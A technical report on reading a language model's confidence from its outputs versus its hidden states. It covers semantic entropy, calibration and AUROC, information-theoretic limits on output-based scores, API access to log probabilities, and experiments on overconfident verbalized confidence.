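# Reading a language model's confidence from its outputs, and what the outputs leave out

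## Confidence, outputs and hidden states: the basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Confidence estimation gives each answer a number that should track how likely it is to be correct, so that a person or program can decide when to check a source or withhold the answer. Most of the methods come from work on single questions with single answers, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of attempts to extend them to systems that plan and use tools over many steps. This report also uses the single-question setting.

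Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein. The model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation, even when its instructions are identical.

Suppose the model answers G12D. Doubt about that answer might show in the probability the model writes when the user asks how sure it is, in how much the answers vary when the user asks the same question ten times, or in the activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to the answer. Anyone with a chat window can collect stated probabilities and repeated answers, but only someone who runs the network can record its activations. These signs can disagree. For example, a model could write "95%" under an answer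 that changes on the next attempt.

### From prompt to text

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors at a position and at earlier ones to update the vector at that position. By the upper layers, the vector at the end of the sotorasib question depends on the whole question. A hidden state is the vector at a given layer and token position, and it typically contains thousands of numbers.

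To choose the next token, the network takes the final layer's hidden state at the last position and converts it into one score, z, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely token, whose probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token.

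Suppose the answer so far reads "KRAS G12", and at the sampling temperature in use the next token has probability 0.6 of being "C" and 0.4 of being "D" (invented figures). Sampling that token ten times will give roughly six Cs and four Ds. A single run gives one letter, and the text doesn't show how probable that letter was.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Programs usually report the logarithms of these probabilities, or "logprobs", because they can be added instead of multiplied. They measure how likely the model is to produce a particular wording, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all mean the same thing. The probability is divided among the three phrasings, so a low probability for any one of them is weak evidence that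 the model would name another city.

Researchers call a probability that a model states in its text, such as "95%", verbalized confidence. The model samples this number like any other text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the token probabilities of the model's answer. A related method, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. It therefore needs token probabilities as well as text.

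### Who can read what

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights (the learned numbers that define the network) private and sells access through an API, an interface that other programs call. The developer can read everything, but customers can read only what the API returns, which for several leading models in 2026 is just text.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes one setting that returns the log probability of every output token and another that adds up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. Developers can also request up to 128 answers to one prompt. But support varies by model, and GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, has neither log probabilities nor an adjustable temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the log probability and temperature settings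 unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the reasoning that otherwise comes before the answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers can collect repeated answers from those two only at the temperature OpenAI has fixed. The changelog entry of 17 November for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol does not mention log probabilities.

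In practice, the data returned can be even less complete. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported getting log probabilities for the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but at least one tester got server errors from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when requesting two or more alternatives per token. These are individual tests of a service that changes without notice, so a researcher planning an experiment would have to repeat them.

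Anthropic offers a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log probabilities, always leaves that field of the response empty, and returns exactly one answer per request. Sampling several answers is still possible, but each needs a separate call. The layer also doesn't return the model's reasoning text. Anthropic directs developers to its native interface for that, but the documented feature there is a summary. Any method that looks for doubt in a written explanation may therefore be applied to text other than what the model generated.

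Google's position is less clear. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Since then, a developer writing as J_Kvt has reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still does. Another user, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message indicating that two Gemini 3-series previews do not support them, although the same request had worked before. Both are user reports, so they show what those developers encountered at the time, not what Google intends.

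Anyone with the hardware can record hidden states from an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, but the software used to serve the model may not return them. TGI, a program that many people use to run such models, returns token log probabilities on request but not normally the full set of scores at each step, according to a contributor to the discussion *Add scores output from TGI*. To get hidden states, a researcher has to run the model in code that keeps the intermediate vectors.

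The experiments researchers can run depend on their access to the model. On the open-weight models LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, Farquhar and colleagues could compare all their methods, including a probe, which is a small classifier they trained to predict from the final hidden state whether the model had answered correctly. GPT-4 exposed neither probabilities nor hidden states at the time, so they could not run the probe or any other method that needed more than text. They instead devised a version of their measure that only counts sampled answers. They add that GPT-4 now exposes both, but OpenAI's reference page supports at most the claim about probabilities, since it lists no setting for requesting hidden states.

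In this report, an *output-based method* computes confidence from what the model emits: its text, repeated samples, or token probabilities where an interface returns them. A *representation-level readout* computes it from hidden states, which stay inside the network unless someone with the weights records them. Token probabilities count as outputs here because the concern is what the output contains, and anyone who draws enough samples at temperature 1 can estimate the probabilities from the frequencies. Lin and colleagues instead class token probabilities with internal states as "white-box" signals, which makes sense if the concern is what a customer can access.

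### Calibration and AUROC

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all the answers that receive confidence p, a share p is correct. Of the answers marked 80%, four in five should be right. Take a model that answers ten questions and states 90% confidence in five of its answers and 60% in the other five:

| Stated confidence | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
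| 60% | 2 | 3 | 40% |

The model is overconfident in both rows, by 10 points in the upper and 20 in the lower. Weighting each gap by the number of answers behind it gives an average of 15 points, a summary that researchers call the expected calibration error. (Ten answers are far too few for a real estimate; one more error in the upper row would move its share by 20 points.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead measures how well the confidence score ranks wrong answers below correct ones. Each point on the curve comes from flagging every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold, then plotting the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of correct answers flagged. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. An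 AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 means that every wrong answer has lower confidence than every correct one, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

The table has four wrong answers and six correct ones, which makes 24 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The three wrong answers at 60% and the four correct answers at 90% form 12 pairs in the right order, which count as 1 each. In ten pairs both answers have the same confidence, and these count as half each. In the remaining two, the wrong answer is at 90% and the correct one at 60%, and these count as 0. The AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

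A model can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If the model had stated 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%, it would have been perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, but its AUROC would still be 0.71 because the order of the answers would not have changed. If it had stated 60% for all ten, it would also have been perfectly calibrated, since six of the ten were right, but its AUROC would have dropped to 0.5. The order is what matters when deciding which answers to hold back. Holding back the five answers the model actually gave 60% raises accuracy from 60% on all ten to 80% on the remaining five.

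If a model gives five answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and one is wrong, no threshold on stated confidence can separate the wrong answer from the four correct ones. A score that measures agreement across repeated samples might, if the wrong answer changed from sample to sample.

### Confabulation and repeated error

People use "hallucination" for almost any false statement by a language model. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a narrower group: answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws. For example, the wrong answer G12D is a confabulation if the model may well answer G12C on the next run. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a plain-language account by the Oxford research group behind the paper, gives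 a test anyone can run, which is to ask the same question again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

This report uses "confabulation" in this sense throughout. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes confabulations as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated generations, but its description includes a cause, insufficient knowledge, which the variation alone does not establish. Some authors use "confabulation" for the opposite case, a wrong answer that the model gives again and again.

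In this report, the opposite case is called a *repeated error*, a wrong answer that the model gives in most or all samples. If ten runs of the sotorasib question all produced G12D, the answer would still be wrong, and asking again wouldn't reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition and suggest several causes: the model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, may fail systematically at some kind of reasoning, or may produce a falsehood because training rewarded it. OATML gives much the same list as a warning of what a check for disagreement will miss. The term "repeated error" describes only the samples and doesn't imply any of these causes.

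The boundary between a confabulation and a repeated error is a matter of degree. Eight answers of G12D and two of G12C count as a repeated error by the definition above, but a reader who takes enough samples to see the G12C answers would still have some reason for doubt. The boundary also depends on the temperature. Near zero, the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time, so a confabulation will look like a repeated error. A claim that a model "always" gives some wrong answer therefore needs to include the number of samples and the temperature.

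### The question

An output-based method can use the model's stated probability, its explanation, any number of samples, and the token probabilities. Suppose a model repeats an error, and all of this evidence looks just as it does for correct answers. The model writes 95%, the samples agree, the answer's tokens have high probability, and the explanation reads well. Can any method that reads only outputs tell that the answer is wrong? If not, do the hidden states contain a sign of the error that doesn't appear in the outputs?

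"Shows no sign" could make the weaker claim that the scores now in use detect nothing, in which case a better score might find something, such as a revealing phrase in the explanation. It could also make the stronger claim that the output contains nothing to detect, so no score computed from it will help. An experiment in which one detector fails is evidence for the weaker claim but leaves the stronger one open.

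The choice of prompts matters too. A model that always answers G12D to the plain question might hedge or change its answer when the user asks it to choose between G12D and G12C, and that response is also output. So an output-based method can include follow-up questions, and "no sign in the output" applies only to the prompts somebody has tried. Looking the drug up in a database may well expose the error, but that information comes from the database and doesn't show whether the model's own output held any sign of the mistake.

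## Theory: what a score computed from outputs can and cannot know

Information theory limits how much a score computed from a model's answers can reveal about whether they are correct. This limit applies to fewer output-based methods than it first seems to.

### The data-processing argument

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero when X is no help in predicting Y. Let C record whether the model's most likely answer to a question is correct, and let H stand for all the hidden states that the network computes from the prompt. A score based on sampled answers follows from H in three steps:

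1. The hidden states and the weights together fix the probability of every possible answer. Call this distribution P.
2. The software draws a set of answers, A, from P, using random numbers that have no connection with the truth.
3. A program computes a score, S, from A. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

Each result depends on C only through the result before it. Under that condition, the data-processing inequality holds:

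I(C; S) ≤ I(C; A) ≤ I(C; P) ≤ I(C; H)

Processing can lose information about correctness but can't add any. In the sotorasib example, ten answers give only a rough estimate of the probabilities in P, and computing their entropy then discards what the answers were. The entropy is zero if all ten answers are G12C, and also if all ten are G12D.

The inequality also holds when no step loses information, so it doesn't show that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the answers do. It doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will beat a particular score either, because H covers every layer and position, while a probe usually reads one vector and may use it poorly.

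The argument applies to scores that use only the answer distribution. Many agreement scores use even less information, because they compare only the final answers. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives an example in which most samples end in "New York City" but reach it through different reasoning, often with unsupported claims. A score that compared the reasoning could detect this disagreement.

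*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information agreement scores lose when they reduce comparisons between answers to a single number. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and used a second program to rate, from 0 to 1, how far each answer implied each of the others. Semantic entropy and several similar scores can be computed from the resulting table of ratings. The researchers then trained a neural network on labelled examples to find the best way to compute a score from the table. For three models and two sets of questions, the best existing score did nearly as well as the network, so a better formula for agreement would probably gain little there. However, the network only approximates the best score the table allows, and the table leaves out the question and the wording of the answers.

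### A thousand unanimous answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each, and all ten answers to each question agree. The agreed answer is correct for 900 questions and wrong for 100. Entropy is −Σ p(g) log p(g), where p(g) is the share of answers in meaning group g. Each question here has one group with a share of 1, so its entropy is zero whether the agreed answer is correct or wrong.

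Any rule that turns entropy into confidence therefore gives all 1,000 answers the same value. If a developer checks a sample of them and sets that value to 0.9, the score is perfectly calibrated. But every correct answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC within the group is 0.5.

Statisticians call this kind of failure grouping loss. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, describe it as the loss from giving one confidence value to answers that have different chances of being correct. They split the expected error of a score into three parts:

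expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 questions are about well-known subjects, on which the model is always right, and 200 are about obscure ones, on which it is right half the time. Overall accuracy is still 90%. If the loss is the squared difference between confidence and outcome, scoring every answer 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.09. The calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, and the remaining 0.05 comes from the obscure questions, where even the best possible score is 0.5. Scoring answers 1.0 on the well-known subjects and 0.5 on the obscure ones would remove the grouping loss and raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.94.

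Chen and colleagues found a real case of this when they asked Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored each answer by its consistency with repeated answers. Confidence closely matched accuracy overall, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. On their measure, however, the average grouping loss was small, at 0.21 against a total squared error of 11.43 (both multiplied by 100). The 0.21 is a lower bound, because nobody knows the true chance of a correct answer to each question. *Beyond calibration* (2022) also gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, for image and language classifiers, and reports large differences in error rate that remain after recalibration.

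A person's name often gives a clue to their nationality and fame, so in this case the question contained some relevant information that the consistency score didn't use.

On real data, the AUROC for unanimous errors can even fall below 0.5. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on errors that the model repeated in all fifteen samples, compared with 0.88 on other errors. This can happen when some of the correct answers vary a little across samples, which gives them higher entropy than the unanimous wrong ones.

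### Three ways round the argument

A database lookup gives the score information about the truth that doesn't come from the model. A second model can do the same. When Xue and colleagues added a second model's answers to the table of ratings, their estimate of the best achievable detection rose, in some cases even when the second model was weaker than the first.

Labelled data also bring in outside knowledge, but they can help a score separate right answers from wrong ones only if its inputs vary between answers. With labels for the 1,000 unanimous answers, a developer could train a classifier to associate obscure subjects with errors, provided it took the question or the content of the answer as input. If its only input were the agreement rating, which is the same for all 1,000, it could learn only to give each answer a score of 0.9.

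Suppose the model answers G12D and the user asks how sure it is. The network computes new hidden states for the follow-up, and these can draw on all the earlier ones. The earlier states stay the same because each depends only on the text up to its position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. The stated probability therefore comes from a new computation on the model's internals, which isn't limited to information in the answer text or the answer distribution. A model that answers G12D in ten samples out of ten could still write "40%" without breaking the inequality, because the information available to the new computation is now limited by the hidden states for the whole conversation.

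P(True) also relies on a second pass through the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) still class it as an external score in *Inside-Out* because it uses only observable token probabilities. Follow-up questions could in theory reveal more than the samples, but only experiments can show whether they do.

The distribution P is specific to one prompt. Rewording the question changes both the hidden states and P, so collecting answers to many prompts gives more information about the weights than sampling one prompt many times.

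*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that this helps. For Gemma 3 27B, sensitivity to the phrasing of the question predicted errors better than the other kinds of uncertainty tested, with an AUROC of 0.761. For Llama 3 8B, variation between samples was the best predictor, at 0.731. The paper attributes the difference to model size, but the two models also come from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every measure was a weak predictor of errors.

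Some errors persist when the prompt changes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports tests in which several people ran GPT-4.1 under different conditions on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In 28% of the distinct cases, everyone got a confident wrong answer, and in 50% at least one person did. The paper cautions that some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. The order of the options also affected the answers, so shuffling them is another prompt variation worth trying.

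### Information that a reader can use

The data-processing inequality also applies to the steps that come before the hidden states. A network with fixed weights computes its hidden states deterministically from the prompt and the generated text, so they can't contain any information about correctness that is missing from that text.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for BERT, an earlier language model, and the grammatical properties researchers had tried to find in it with probes. If every sentence produces different vectors, the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They argued that searching the vectors for grammar is pointless by that measure, because the answer follows from the mathematics.

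*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later showed that the assumption about different vectors is a good one for the type of network behind current language models. They proved that, after random initialization and any finite number of ordinary training steps, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final hidden state at the last position. They found no such collision in billions of comparisons on six models. They also gave an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly from the hidden states at all its positions. The proof doesn't cover every real system. For example, quantization, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision, can create collisions.

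If the text determines the hidden states, someone with the text, the weights and enough computing power could recompute every activation. In that case, "absent from the output" must mean that a reader with limited capacity, such as a person comparing ten answers or a small classifier, cannot recover the information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information that takes the reader's limited computing power into account. In their example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else, the plain text is far more useful.

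Their measure starts from a set of prediction rules, V, that the reader can apply. V might contain all linear classifiers, or all neural networks of a given size. Each rule f assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and it pays a penalty of −log p when it gave probability p to the outcome that occurred. The usable information, or V-information, from X to Y is the reduction in the lowest average penalty when the rule can use X:

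I_V(X → Y) = min E[−log f(∅)(y)] − min E[−log f(x)(y)]

Both minimums are over the rules in V, E is the average over cases, and ∅ means the rule has no input. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

In the example of the 1,000 unanimous answers, the best rule without any input gives each answer a 0.9 chance of being correct, for an average log loss of 0.47 bits. The entropy score is the same for every answer, so it can't reduce that loss, and its V-information is zero. If a linear classifier can use the hidden states to separate the well-known subjects from the obscure ones, its loss is zero on the 800 answers about well-known subjects and one bit on each of the 200 about obscure ones, an average of 0.20 bits. The hidden states would then have 0.27 bits of usable information for that classifier.

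Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through processing. Decrypting a message increases the information a reader can use, and a network's layers may likewise make the information in a question's text more usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

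In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to probes. They rejected Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion that probing is pointless, arguing that the purpose of a probe is not to estimate mutual information. Their method trains one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline and the hidden states together. The difference in performance measures what the hidden states add for that family of probes. Using word identity as the baseline, they found that part-of-speech information not available from the word alone stays accessible in deeper layers than earlier methods had suggested.

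For error detection, the baseline should be the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the incremental gain as

gain = AUROC(output and hidden states) − AUROC(output alone)

The output baseline includes the prompt, the generated text, agreement across samples, and token probabilities. A probe can have a high AUROC by itself and still add almost nothing to this baseline if the output already makes the same errors easy to spot. A high AUROC therefore isn't evidence that the output lacked the signal.

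Researchers disagree about how to choose V. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, since it gives the closest estimate of the information present. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. In error detection, a powerful probe with enough labels might learn which topics the model gets wrong without finding any internal sign of doubt. A classifier trained on the questions alone might learn the same thing. Any difference in performance between a well-trained probe and an untrained agreement score could therefore come from the probe's access to the model's activations, its training on labels, or both.

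### Three cases

A sign of an error can be in the output, only in the hidden states, or in neither. Which of these applies depends on the reader's capacity and on the prompts tried.

Some errors leave a signal in the output. If a model answers G12D in six samples and G12C in four, counting the answers gives a reason for doubt. A model that always answers G12D but gives 40% when asked for its confidence also provides a signal. A probe may detect these errors too, and may take less compute than drawing ten samples, but the output is enough to detect them.

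**Signal in the hidden states only.** The model answers G12D every time and nothing in its outputs distinguishes the answer from a correct one, but a probe of the hidden states marks it as suspect. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where an internal score ranks a model's correct answers above wrong ones better than any external score does. An experiment can only compare the internal score with the external scores it includes, so assigning an example to this case is always provisional. If a new follow-up question exposed the error, the example would move to the first case.

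*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an artificial task. In the prompt, KEY1 is set to "apple" and, after 256 tokens of filler, KEY2 is set to "banana". After more filler, the model has to give KEY1. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, often chose the wrong word. On those errors, a linear probe of the final layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Karim and colleagues conclude that the model had the answer available but failed to use it.

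The example is limited evidence about facts for two reasons. First, the right word is in the prompt, so anyone who reads the prompt carefully can see the error. Second, the model computes the scores for all possible next tokens from the final-layer state in a short calculation. The probe shows that the model's chosen word lacked the information, but an output-based method with access to all the token probabilities might have found it, perhaps because "apple" was in second place.

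A wrong answer may leave no sign of doubt in either the outputs or the hidden states. If the training data repeatedly and wrongly gave G12D as the target of sotorasib, the model may have learned it as a fact. The network could then retrieve it the same way it retrieves true facts, with no internal sign of doubt for a probe to find. Because the hidden states still identify the question, a probe trained with suitable labels could learn that the model gets questions about this drug wrong, but that knowledge would come from the labels.

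*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives indirect evidence that such errors exist. It separates errors that persist across different prompts from errors that vary at random. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, persisted. On Med-HALT, a medical test, a much larger share varied. Models that learned popular myths as facts would produce the TruthfulQA pattern, but so would models whose hidden states contained a sign of the error that never reached the output. Repeated prompting can't distinguish the two explanations. A failed probe can't rule out the second, because another probe or another layer might succeed.

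### Why labelled errors matter

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines what a detector could learn from examples with unlimited time and computing power. The paper assumes a list of possible worlds, each consisting of the statements that are true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world as the real one, K, and also picks G, the set of statements that the language model can output. The language model hallucinates if G contains even one statement that isn't in K.

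The detector receives true statements one at a time. The adversary chooses the order but must eventually include every statement in K. At each step, the detector can check whether particular statements belong to G, then gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its verdicts are correct after some finite number of steps.

The first theorem is that a detector can succeed for every choice of K and G if and only if a learner could identify the real world from the same stream of true statements. In 1980, Dana Angluin characterized the collections for which this identification is possible, and few meet her condition.

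To prove the equivalence, first suppose a learner can identify K. The detector then checks more and more of G against the learner's current guess. Conversely, suppose a detector exists. The stream of true statements eventually rules out any candidate world that lacks one of them, but it never rules out a candidate that contains all of K plus some false statements. The learner therefore runs the detector on each candidate as if it were a language model's output, and the detector flags those that contain falsehoods. Eventually, the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is K.

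A small example shows how true statements can be insufficient for detecting hallucinations. A language model outputs an endless list of statements, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all of them are true, or only the first n are, for some n. The adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly until the detector concludes that the model hallucinates, then adds statement 2 and waits for that conclusion again, then adds statement 3, and so on. If at some stage the detector never reaches that conclusion, the adversary makes the statements shown so far the only true ones, and the detector is wrong forever after. If the detector reaches it at every stage, all the statements turn out to be true, and the detector is wrong infinitely often.

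(Karbasi and colleagues' own example uses the multiples of each whole number, and they say that no detector exists for it. This appears to be a mistake. The smallest number in the stream eventually shows whose multiples they are, so a learner can identify the set and a detector can use the result.)

In the second theorem, the stream instead includes every statement, true or false, with a correct label. Detection is then always possible. The detector checks whether the model can output each statement labelled false, and reports hallucination as soon as it finds one the model can output. This works because any falsehood the model can output will eventually appear in the stream.

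The theorems assume conditions far from those of everyday error detection. The labels are never wrong, there are no prompts, and the second result requires a list that eventually includes every false statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector would need and whether noisy labels would be enough. The detector also judges the model as a whole, so it can correctly report that a model sometimes produces falsehoods without identifying which answers are wrong.

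Karbasi and colleagues' negative result applies to detectors whose verdicts must eventually be perfect in every possible world. A practical score only has to rank wrong answers below correct ones more often than chance, and semantic entropy does that for many confabulations without any labelled errors. Karbasi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because their assumptions are idealized, the result is a strong sign that real detection is even harder. The result has clearer implications for repeated errors, because a collection of true statements, however large, may not be enough to show that a model's consistent answer is false. Neither a probe nor a text classifier can be built on the assumption that a statement is false because it is missing from the collection.

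## Elicitation experiments: stated probabilities and features of explanations

A detector trained on labelled errors needs someone to find the errors first. Asking the model how sure it is requires no labels and works in any chat window. In theory, the reply can reveal doubt that repeated samples don't show, but experiments are needed to establish how often it does.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask for the answer and a percentage in the same prompt. For the sotorasib question, it might read:

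> Which mutant protein does the cancer drug sotorasib target? (A) KRAS G12C, (B) KRAS G12D, (C) BRAF V600E, (D) EGFR L858R. Reply with one letter and the percentage chance that it is right.

If the model writes "B, 95", a program extracts the number and records a confidence of 0.95 in a wrong answer.

A researcher can instead ask for the percentage in a second turn, after the model has answered. The researcher can then show the model any answer, including one from a different sample. Another option is to ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each. A model that would write 95% for G12D alone might write 60% for G12D and 35% for G12C if it has to list both. On a verbal scale, the model picks a phrase such as "almost certain" or "unlikely", and the researcher converts it to a number.

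Researchers can compute P(True) by dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has probability 0.56 and "False" has 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.70. A stated percentage is coarser. If the model has a 0.6 chance of writing "95" and a 0.4 chance of writing "70", it will write "95" every time at temperature zero, and the output won't show that "70" had a 0.4 chance.

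Details of the procedure can change the result. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for answers and confidence on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The prompt defined a confidence of 0 as a pure guess, but guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the stated confidences aren't strictly probabilities. This doesn't affect AUROC.

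When Cacioli's program couldn't find a confidence value in a reply, it recorded 50. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the first version of the paper reported an AUROC of 0.53 for that model. Excluding these default values raised the AUROC to 0.80, but only 518 questions remained, and they may not be typical of the full set.

### Early results, 2022 to 2024

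*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), using models trained at Anthropic. Larger models judged their own answers better, and models improved further when they were shown several of their own samples before judging one of them. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) trained GPT-3 to write a confidence beside its answers to arithmetic problems. Its confidence remained moderately well calibrated on kinds of problems not in the training set.

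Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested chat models trained on human preference ratings. The probabilities these models stated were often better calibrated than the token probabilities of their answers. Both measures were imperfect, however, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that the stated probabilities were still too high when the prompt simply asked for a number. According to *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared many prompts in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* and found overconfidence throughout, with most stated values between 80% and 100%.

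### Overconfidence and the ceiling effect

Newer models are often overconfident too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the test buried the relevant evidence.

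The gap can be much larger on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's average stated probability of resolving a conjecture was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of them. The average squared difference between its confidence and the outcome was 0.351. Stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have reduced this to about 0.09. The model still tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved, so its probabilities were somewhat useful for ranking conjectures by how likely it was to resolve them.

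Not every model is overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified on all four types of question. It also had the lowest squared error of any model tested. Two models did better than the human tester, but one person is a weak standard for human performance.

A more serious problem for error detection is the ceiling effect, in which nearly all stated confidences bunch near the top of the scale. Lowering every number can correct overconfidence, but it doesn't separate answers that were given the same confidence.

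*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the effect in a preregistered study, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before the data were collected. Seven small open-weight models answered 524 trivia questions at temperature zero and stated a percentage confidence for each answer. On average, 91.7% of the readable confidences were 95 or higher. Two of the models never stated a confidence below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and because most confidences were at the ceiling, these values depended mostly on the few that weren't.

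*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* refers to a finding that confidence was uninformative in "seven frontier models". It appears to mean these seven, which have 3 to 9 billion parameters and are far from the frontier. Cacioli also used a screening procedure that classified all seven models' confidence as "Invalid". In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), he later reported that the first version of that procedure's paper and two companion papers contained errors that change their headline results. The share of confidences at 95 or higher is a simple count, so it doesn't depend on the screen.

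Models that reason at length before answering show the same pattern. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and those for wrong answers also clustered near the top of the scale.

The effect is weaker in larger models but still present. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of its answers and was right on 85% of those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those.

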